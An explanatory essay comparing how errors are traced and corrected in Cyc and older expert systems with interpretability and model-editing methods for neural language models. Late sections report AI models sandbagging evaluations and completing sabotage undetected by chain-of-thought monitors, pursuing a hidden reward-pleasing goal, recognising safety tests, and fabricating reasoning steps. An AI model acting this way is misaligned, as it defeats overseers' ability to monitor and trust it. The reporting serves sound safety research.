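The right repair depends on what the people who wrote the assertions meant, and the nine lines fit at least two explanations. Whoever wrote assertion 5 may have been thinking of birds and left the word out because a poultry farm has no other egg-laying animals, in which case limiting the rule to birds restores the intended meaning. Or whoever wrote assertion 9 may have wanted the zoo to treat only its hens the way the farm does, in which case the link is too broad.

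An engineer at Cycorp could look up who entered an assertion and ask that person. This helps only if the person still works there and remembers. It may also be hard to find out who has taken over the subject. In 2019, the anonymous former employee who described hand-written algorithms in Cyc's client projects also wrote that responsibilities at Cycorp were unclear and kept shifting.

The medical program MYCIN had the same problem. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes an attempt to teach medical students with its rules. He found that the rules alone did not explain why they were right, although in theory students should have understood them because they came from human experts. Part of the reason was that the rule writers had built a strategy for questioning patients into the order of the conditions.

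A rule might check that a patient is over 17 before asking whether she is an alcoholic. The age limit could reflect a medical fact about the disease, or it could be there only to stop the program from asking this question about young children. A maintainer who wants to extend the rule to 16-year-olds needs to know which reason applies.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe a common type of system in which experts' knowledge governs most of the behaviour, usually as ready-made tactics rather than first principles. They note that explicit representations often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. For example, nothing in Assertion 5 shows that it stops being reliable outside a poultry farm.

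PROSE's rules came from several sources. Two types of circuit pack shared a seven-slot shelf in AT&T's equipment, so one rule limited the number of packs of one type to seven minus the number of the other. Other rules existed because the marketing department wanted them, or because they made a product easier to order or cheaper to manufacture. If AT&T had redesigned the shelf with eight slots, a maintainer would have needed to change the limits that came from the hardware and leave marketing's alone. She could not have told which were which by reading only a formula such as "at most seven minus the number of the other type".

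Wright and colleagues give a more encouraging account of how their team dealt with this. Product experts helped review the encoded knowledge and often cleared up misunderstandings about how customers could order a product. With a little help from someone who knew the language, experts from a range of engineering and business backgrounds could easily understand what the developers had written. This is good evidence that people can inspect hand-written knowledge, although it comes from the developers and includes no measurements. PROSE also had the advantage over Cyc of covering a narrow subject, with official engineering drawings to check against, and of using a language too simple to express negation, so nobody could have written "mammals do not lay eggs" in it.

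### XCON's maintenance record

XCON provides better evidence about how much work repeated changes take, because the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) relied on it every day. Before XCON, DEC employees checked orders by hand for components that would not work together. *The Formative Years*, by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist John McDermott, explains that the program, then called R1, took a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer and worked out what to add or replace to complete the order. The program also drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. John McDermott is not the Drew McDermott who criticised wishful mnemonics.

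DEC's factories began using the program regularly in January 1980, when it had about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. At 6,200 rules, that is roughly 3,100 a year, or twelve every working day. Wright and colleagues, citing a 1988 publication by Bachant, give a similar figure of 40 to 50 percent. The two figures are not independent, because Judith Bachant, who worked on XCON at DEC, also co-wrote the 1987 paper.

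Most of these changes were probably made to cover the new products DEC kept releasing, not to correct mistakes, since a configurator is of little use for a product it has no rules about. Wright and colleagues found that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, and that their engineers could not control the timing. Common sense changes much more slowly, so XCON's figures are a poor guide to how many of Cyc's assertions need revision each year.

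They are more useful as evidence about what happens to a rule base that people keep revising. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. An outsider therefore could not have judged from its performance how hard it was to maintain.

DEC responded with RIME, a new rule-based language in which it began to write XCON's successor. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call maintaining XCON a "nightmare". They explain that in large systems of this kind, it is usually unclear from the rules what job each one does, which makes them hard to understand and change. According to Wright and colleagues, no one person could keep up with all of DEC's products, so the XCON team divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise in part of the subject.

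Bachant (1988) describes RIME as a programming methodology that helps knowledge engineers design and build an expert system. It was also groundwork for a possible tool to automate some of their work. Bachant acknowledged that when the team considered building such a tool, their understanding of XCON's task seemed incomplete, even though the program performed well in daily use. XCON's maintainers had thousands of readable rules but no full account of what those rules did together.

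RIME's results are less clear. Soloway and colleagues assessed it while DEC was still writing the new version, so they were judging its potential to make maintenance easier. A fair test would have had maintainers make the same changes in both versions, then compared how long the changes took and how many working orders they broke.

Yen and colleagues built a system called CLASP to separate a rule's purpose from how the program carries it out. One of their rules applies when a driver opens a car door, and makes the program display the car's status. Separate pieces of code, called methods, warn about low tyre pressure or brake fluid. A maintainer can add a battery warning by writing another method, without changing the rule. CLASP also lets the author specify whether the program should use every method that applies or only the most specific one, so a maintainer can see what will happen when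 several apply. The design looks sensible, but Yen and colleagues illustrate its benefits with a simple example, not a system the size of XCON.

Modules also reduce how much a maintainer has to know. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a program that converted astronomers' proposals into the details needed to schedule observations. The paper recommends dividing the program's rules into groups, so that someone changing one rule has to understand fewer others. How well this works depends on how many connections remain between the groups. In the zoo example, a single link between two contexts was enough to cause the error about Pat.

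### Keeping copies of Cyc in step

A correction can also fail to reach everyone who needs it. AT&T built PROSE mainly to solve this problem. The official information about its products was in engineering drawings, but not everyone could read them, so employees had copied the ordering information into paper guides, spreadsheets and small computer programs. These copies often became outdated. PROSE replaced them with one knowledge base, which salespeople, engineers and customer service clerks used through different screens.

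Cyc is also a single knowledge base in principle, but the former employee described many copies of it. Each copy was an image, a running version of the system that regularly saved its state so that staff could restart it. An ontologist could start her own image, make changes there and send them to the central images. The former employee said this arrangement was older than modern version control, the software programmers use to track and combine each other's changes, and that things "can get hairy" when the copies diverge too much.

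Suppose one engineer limits assertion 5 to birds in her copy and adds that hens are birds. Meanwhile, a colleague working in an older copy adds Gus, a goose, to the zoo, along with the fact that geese lay eggs. In the colleague's copy, the system correctly concludes that Gus gets grain. After both sets of changes reach the central copy, the system cannot draw that conclusion there, because nobody has entered that geese are birds.

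Both engineers made sensible changes and got the right answers in their own copies. They edited different assertions, so software that only checked whether two people had changed the same line would find no conflict. The nightly tests Jarrold described replayed everyone's edits in a fresh copy of Cyc. They were a better safeguard, but they would catch this error only if someone had stored a question about Gus.

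The former employee wrote that Cycorp had worked on its own equivalent of Git, a version-control program, to ease such problems, and thought it was mostly finished but not widely adopted. Even if everyone had used it, the engineers would still have needed to check what their combined changes implied.

Cycorp also created separate branches of the knowledge base for particular projects and delivered them to customers in their own images. A separate branch can protect a customer from someone else's mistaken edit, but a correction to the central copy may not reach the customer until somebody transfers it. A correction made for one customer may never reach the central copy. The former employee gave no figures for how often either happened, and Cycorp may have improved its tools since 2019.

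### What microtheories contain and what they hide

Within one copy of Cyc, how far a correction reaches depends on which contexts inherit from which. The zoo context uses assertions from the farm and base contexts, but neither uses anything from the zoo. So if the engineer enters the exception for platypuses in the zoo context, it cannot change an answer in the farm context. This is a considerable advantage over Cyc's original single pool of assertions, which had no such boundary.

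Microtheories do much less to contain the effects of a correction when other contexts inherit from the one being corrected. If an engineer responsible for the farm rewrites assertion 5, she also changes the zoo's answers. She can't see this by reading the farm's assertions, because the link between the two contexts is stored in the zoo context. She could test every question about the farm, find nothing wrong, and still have removed the answer about Henny.

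Because the links are explicit, a program could warn her by listing every context that inherits from the farm. For a very general assertion in Cyc, though, the list might include thousands of the roughly 10,000 named contexts. It would also show only where answers could change, so she would still have to query those contexts to find where they did.

Contexts also make it easy to leave out a condition that a sentence depends on, such as that the farm's egg-laying animals are all birds. An engineer has to make being a bird a condition of the rule itself. If she instead added "Every animal that lays eggs is a bird" to the farm context, the zoo context would inherit that sentence too, and the system would conclude that Pat is a bird.

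Another solution is to replace assertion 9 with a narrower link. The engineer could create a context for the zoo's poultry yard, move Henny into it, and give only that context access to the farm's rules. The system would then infer that Henny eats grain, without inferring that Pat or a crocodile added later has feathers. The new context must not inherit from the zoo context, or it would inherit the fact that Pat is a platypus and the original error would return there. A keeper who asked in the zoo context what Henny eats would get no answer, so she would have to know to ask in the poultry yard context.

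## How learned networks fare on the same tasks

To predict what a learned network will answer about Pat the platypus, researchers must work with billions of weights instead of reading nine lines. They first have to find something in the network that they can read.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a unit in the network that combines many incoming numbers into one. Checking which texts give a single neuron a high value is an obvious first step, but it usually doesn't work because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot have a separate neuron for each.

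An invented network with two neurons and three concepts illustrates the problem:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eggs | 1 | 0 |
| Feathers | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Grain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for feathers as for grain, so that neuron alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The values of both neurons together identify the concept, as long as few concepts are present at once. If all three are present, the values on each neuron add up to zero, the same as when none are present.

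A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that recovers concepts from mixtures like this. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

*f* = *g*(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df*

Here *x* is the list of neuron values and *f* is a longer list of features. *E* and *b* are the encoder's weights and constants, and *g* sets low values to zero. The decoder's weights, *D*, turn the features back into *x̂*, an estimate of the neuron values. Researchers train the autoencoder to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping only a few features active at a time.

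In the invented network, a good encoder has one feature for each row of the table. To compute a feature's value, the encoder multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that row and adds the results. When feathers are present, the result is about 1 for the feathers feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. After *g* sets the negative values to zero, only the feathers feature is active. In a real network nobody knows the rows beforehand, so training has to find them.

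Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, used a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. It predicts what a layer of neurons will pass on to later layers instead of reproducing the layer's current values. They used one with 30 million features to describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024.

Liu's estimate of the number of assertions in Cyc is also 30 million, but a feature is more like one of Cyc's constants, such as `Platypus`, than like an assertion. Someone who read all 30 million labels would learn roughly which concepts the network can represent, but not what it would conclude from them.

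### How features get their labels

Features don't come with names, so a researcher labels one by looking at passages in which it is active and writing down what they have in common. Lindsey and colleagues describe some of their labels as very rough. For example, one of the features they grouped under "Texas" is active in text about the state's law and government, but the label doesn't include that detail.

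Researchers can check a label for part of a network against text they did not use when choosing it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this for parts of a small network that seemed to have a clear meaning in one task. Some kept exactly the same meaning across all the text the network had trained on, but others did not.

A stronger check is to change a feature while the network is running. If the feature represents Texas, suppressing it should affect answers that depend on Texas but not other answers. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust a label to fit the result.

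Wentworth argued that logical systems and neural networks face the same labelling problem, but a Cyc engineer's label records what she intended, whereas a researcher labels a network's feature after seeing what activates it. The researcher's label is therefore a hypothesis about the network's behaviour that has some evidence from the start, although it doesn't reflect any designer's intention.

### Words that a network is ready to produce

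Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to read words from a network without anyone writing labels. At each layer, the network has an internal state, a list of numbers that later layers build on. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in this state would affect the network's final state, now and later in the text, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. They call the resulting tool the Jacobian lens:

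lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here *h* is the internal state at some layer, and *J* is the table of average effects for that layer. *W* is the network's table for converting its final state into a score for each word or piece of a word. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of the words that this state would, on average, make the network more likely to produce.

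When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the count. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other tests, the lens showed signs that a network had recognised a bug in code or an instruction hidden in a page of search results.

The words come from the network's measured effect on its own output, so a researcher cannot mislabel them through wishful thinking, but she can still misread them. For example, the lens would show the same word for all the different kinds of "in", which have separate symbols in Cyc. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token (one entry in the network's vocabulary), and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It cannot display most of the network's features.

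Outsiders can try the method, but not most of Cycorp's tools. *J-Space*, an article from Hugging Face, which hosts public AI models, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Predicting a network's mistakes by reading it

None of these tools lets someone predict a network's answers in general without running it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came closer by training small language models on Python code and forcing almost all the weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person may be able to follow them.

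For each of 20 simple tasks, a program removed as much of the network as it could while the network could still do the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation with the right kind of mark has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It works roughly like this:

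1. It marks every opening bracket.
2. It averages these marks over all the text so far.
3. If the average is high enough, it produces two closing brackets. Otherwise it produces one.

A reader who understands these steps can predict that the network will give a very long nested list one closing bracket when it needs two. The average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give only 0.01. When Gao and colleagues tried such lists, the network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

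The researchers worked out the failure from the circuit and then ran the network to check, which is strong evidence that reading a network can help someone predict its behaviour. But the tasks were very simple. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a working day.

These sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had not managed to build one with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping it readable, though larger sparse networks did combine ability and readability better.

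Researchers also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, the ordinary network became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This method might eventually let people study an ordinary network through a readable one, but the result is preliminary and comes from small models.

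*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such networks pass two complementary checks of whether a person can interpret them individually. The same is not true of ordinary networks, so this does not yet help anyone interpret the models that people use.

### Tracing one answer with an attribution graph

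An attribution graph is the nearest thing a learned network has to a justification. It is a diagram of the features that contributed to one answer and how strongly each influenced the others. Lindsey and colleagues build one in three stages:

1. They replace the network's neurons with the transcoder's features. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on methods, calls the result a replacement model. They add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
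2. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They remove the weak contributions and group features with related meanings by hand.

In an introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A graph of the model's features shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital and lead to "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the network seems to use both the two-step method and a shortcut.

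The researchers then tested this explanation on the original network. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the network named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the network gave an answer that was not a capital. Finally, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the network answered "Sacramento".

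These tests make it very likely that the network used the "Texas" step. However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing the explanation can take longer.

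### How a graph differs from a justification

A Cyc justification comes from the engine's record of the assertions it used. An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original network, so the graph is a hypothesis about how the network reached its answer. The error terms have no interpretation. The graph also holds fixed how the network moved information from one word to another, so it doesn't explain why the network moved it that way.

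A graph also differs from a Cyc justification in its contents. If Cyc answered "Houston", its justification might contain the false assertion "The capital of Texas is Houston", which anyone who knows the United States could reject. A graph for the same mistake would contain features for Texas, capitals and Houston, with a number for the strength of each connection. The inspector could see roughly where the answer went wrong, but she would have no false sentence to delete and could not ask a person whether each condition is true.

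Lindsey and colleagues traced one real error, in which the model named the wrong paper when asked for one by a particular researcher. Their evidence suggests that "can't answer the question" features are active by default in conversations, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The researcher's name was familiar enough to do this, although the model could not correctly name one of the researcher's papers.

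This resembles a Cyc default with an exception that applies too broadly. An engineer could repair the exception by adding a condition. Researchers could change whether the network attempted an answer by strengthening or weakening the relevant features during a run, but this adjusts many answers at once.

### What written reasoning adds

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before answering. This text, often called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than an attribution graph and requires no special tools. Another program can also search large amounts of it for signs of problems. If a model adds two numbers wrongly halfway through a calculation, a reader may find the mistake immediately.

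The text a model writes does not record its internal computation the way a justification does. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found a model working backwards from a target answer, making up the value of an intermediate step so that the calculation would reach that answer. To someone reading only the text, the calculation would have looked ordinary.

Developers still rely on written reasoning to monitor their models, but recent evidence suggests that it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, calls this a "substantial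 decrease" compared with previous models.

In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitor noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol overall, so these results mostly concern what Astra can do when instructed to evade a monitor. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

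### Finding errors that nobody has noticed

Language models are much easier to test than Cyc, because anyone can write a question in English and the model will nearly always attempt an answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,249 factual questions from three existing collections, more than seven times as many as Cycorp had stored in 2004. Llama-3-8b, an open model from 2024, got 10,467 of them (54 percent) wrong.

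Nobody could have produced that list by reading the weights, because a weight cannot be false on its own. For the same reason, nobody can search the weights for contradictions the way a theorem prover searches assertions. An inspector can only test for them by comparing the network's answers to related questions. A failed test shows that the network gives a wrong answer but not why, and tests cover only what somebody thought to ask.

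A search through features can expose problems that ordinary questions miss. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to score well with the program that graded its answers, even where that program had known biases. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features for these biases were active in every conversation with a user, including those unrelated to recipes. An auditor could therefore look for unexpected features that are always active, without first thinking of a question that would reveal the bias.

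Gurnee and colleagues found similar signs with the Jacobian lens. In a model trained to write malicious code, the words it was ready to produce included "secretly" and "trick". The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, which suggests that the network had identified the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways the test had not revealed. A model can therefore pass a test partly because it has identified it as one, a problem that Cyc's stored questions don't have.

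In both of the deliberately trained models, as in Randall Davis's TEIRESIAS session, people had introduced the fault and knew what it was. An unknown fault would be harder to recognise among 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important safety problems, so finding nothing with it is only slight evidence that a model is safe. The mistake with long nested lists is a better example of discovery, because nobody had planted it.

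### How ROME changes a fact

Editing a network's weights is the closest equivalent to rewriting an assertion. Meng and colleagues introduced an influential method, ROME, in 2022. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", which a model correctly completes with "French". Researchers often use false edits, such as changing this answer to "English", because the network can't already have learned the new answer.

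1. The method looks for the word and the layer where a change to the network's internal state most strongly affects the answer. The word is usually the last part of the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. It records *k*, the list of numbers that enters a table of weights, *W*, at that point. Normally *W* turns *k* into an output that leads to "French". The method makes small repeated adjustments to this output until it finds a version, *m*, that leads to "English".
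3. It calculates a change to the weights, Δ, so that the new table turns *k* into something close to *m*.

The change should also leave other answers alone. Liu and colleagues write the goal that ROME and its successors share as finding the Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(*W* + Δ)*kᵢ* − *mᵢ*‖ + λ Σ ‖(*W* + Δ)*kⱼ* − *mⱼ*‖

The first sum covers the facts to change. The second covers a sample of other inputs, for which *mⱼ* is what the network produced before the change. The number λ sets the weight given to preserving those outputs.

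The formula depends mostly on the name and the new answer, and little on the words between them. Liu and colleagues suspected that such edits merely connect "Darrieux" to "English". To test this, they asked edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English". They did so even after an edit based on the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". All nine methods the researchers tried failed on negated sentences in all four data sets.

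An engineer who replaces "French" with "English" in a Cyc assertion doesn't have this problem, because the engine treats a statement and its negation differently by design.

### Whether the edit works in ordinary use

Earlier papers reported that model editing succeeded about 96 percent of the time. But when Yang and colleagues tried six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, had answered incorrectly, the methods corrected an average of 38.5 percent of the answers. ROME did better than most, at 58.5 percent.

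Most of the difference came from how researchers had tested the edits. Many earlier tests supplied the correct answer word by word as the model wrote, so an early mistake could not spoil the rest. They also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let a model finish by itself, it might name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and then keep repeating his name. Another answer correctly dated April Fools' Day to April 1st, then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

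### Implied facts and neighbouring facts

Changing one fact should often change others. If a footballer moves to a new club, the network should change its answer about which city he plays in, but not about his nationality. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for five editing methods on GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did so. But 64.7 percent of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

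That second figure seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that single edits had only minor side effects, probably because the two groups asked different kinds of questions. After an edit about the photographer Grete Stern's husband, Yang and colleagues might ask when a clock tower in London was built. Huang and colleagues asked about facts close to the edited one, where damage is more likely. Huang and colleagues also propose a new method that improves both measures by at least 7 percent, so they had some interest in showing that existing methods do badly.

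Edited networks have particular trouble using a new fact as one step in a longer answer. According to *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a model may correctly name a country's new prime minister after an edit but fail to give the prime minister's party. A network's weights contain no record of which answers depended on the old fact, so an editor has nothing like Cyc's truth maintenance.

Written reasoning can also keep a successful edit to a model's weights from changing its answer. *CRANE* (2026) tested models that reason about images as well as text. When an edited fact contradicted an image, a model's written reasoning could override the fact even though the edit was correctly in place. This may be desirable if the edited fact is false.

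### Thousands of edits

A large system in daily use needs many changes, as XCON did. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell to about 10 percent, and ROME's fell almost to zero. A form of ordinary additional training had the highest success rate, 40.5 percent, but it ruined most of the unrelated answers. A method called GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, left unrelated answers intact, but only about 2 percent of its corrections succeeded.

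Later work is more encouraging, though its results vary. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 100 edits with most weight-editing methods reduced the accuracy of reasoning models nearly to zero. AlphaEdit, a newer method, kept accuracy close to its original level. But in *MEMOIR* (2025), AlphaEdit averaged only 0.01 out of 1 after 7,000 edits. The paper's own method, also called MEMOIR, averaged 0.92 after 7,000 edits and 0.88 after 15,000.

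In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) keep their edits in a separate memory attached to one layer, and report scores above 0.93 after 50,000 edits. These scores may not be comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, because results can depend heavily on the kind of test. In *MEMOIR*, GRACE succeeded on essentially all of its 7,000 edits to a Llama-3 model. Yang and colleagues also got a near-perfect score for GRACE on the same set of questions with the older kind of test, but the score was less than 4 percent when the model had to answer normally.

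Some newer methods do change the weights and still survive long sequences. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, attribute this to a step that puts every edit on a common scale. For each edit, the method collects a list of numbers, *z*, describing the network's state and the change it needs. It then subtracts the average over all edits so far, *μ*, and divides by their standard deviation, *σ*:

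*z′* = (*z* − *μ*) / *σ*

This helps keep later weight changes small and reduces interference between them. In tests with up to 20,000 edits, removing the step made performance collapse, while keeping it let earlier edits improve the success of later ones. *UltraEdit* (2025), which describes one of these methods, claims stable performance over 2 million edits. It also acknowledges that the edited models' performance was not evaluated at that scale, probably meaning their more general abilities.

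Most of these experiments used open models with 6 to 8 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models. A developer can also correct a model's answers without changing the weights, by having it look up corrections in an outside store when it answers. Yang and colleagues note that this may work better for answering questions, although they did not test it. People could read and correct each entry, but they would still have to check that the model used it.

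### The four tasks side by side

Cyc and language models can do very different things, so comparing how easy they are to inspect does not compare two ways to build the same system. Language models answer questions on almost any subject and write working programs. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Cyc answers questions within the subjects its staff have formalised. Of the learned networks covered here, the small sparse models that complete Python code are the ones people can read most fully, and they are also the least capable.

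| Task | Cyc | Learned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers | A reader can probably work out short derivations in a small context, but not how a long search will end. | Reading has predicted mistakes in small sparse networks. For ordinary ones, people mostly have to run the network. |
| Tracing a bad answer | A justification lists the assertions behind an answer. It is little help when an answer or an exception is missing. | Attribution graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts and need testing. Written reasoning is easy to read but may not show the real cause. |
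| Finding unknown errors | Stored tests, searches for contradictions and reviews of new conclusions each cover a small part of the knowledge base. | Large tests find many wrong answers quickly. Feature searches have mostly found faults that researchers planted. |
| Correcting errors | An engineer can rewrite one sentence exactly and list the stored conclusions that depend on it, but may still lose good answers. | Single edits often work but can damage neighbouring facts. Newer methods survive thousands of edits, mostly in lenient tests. |
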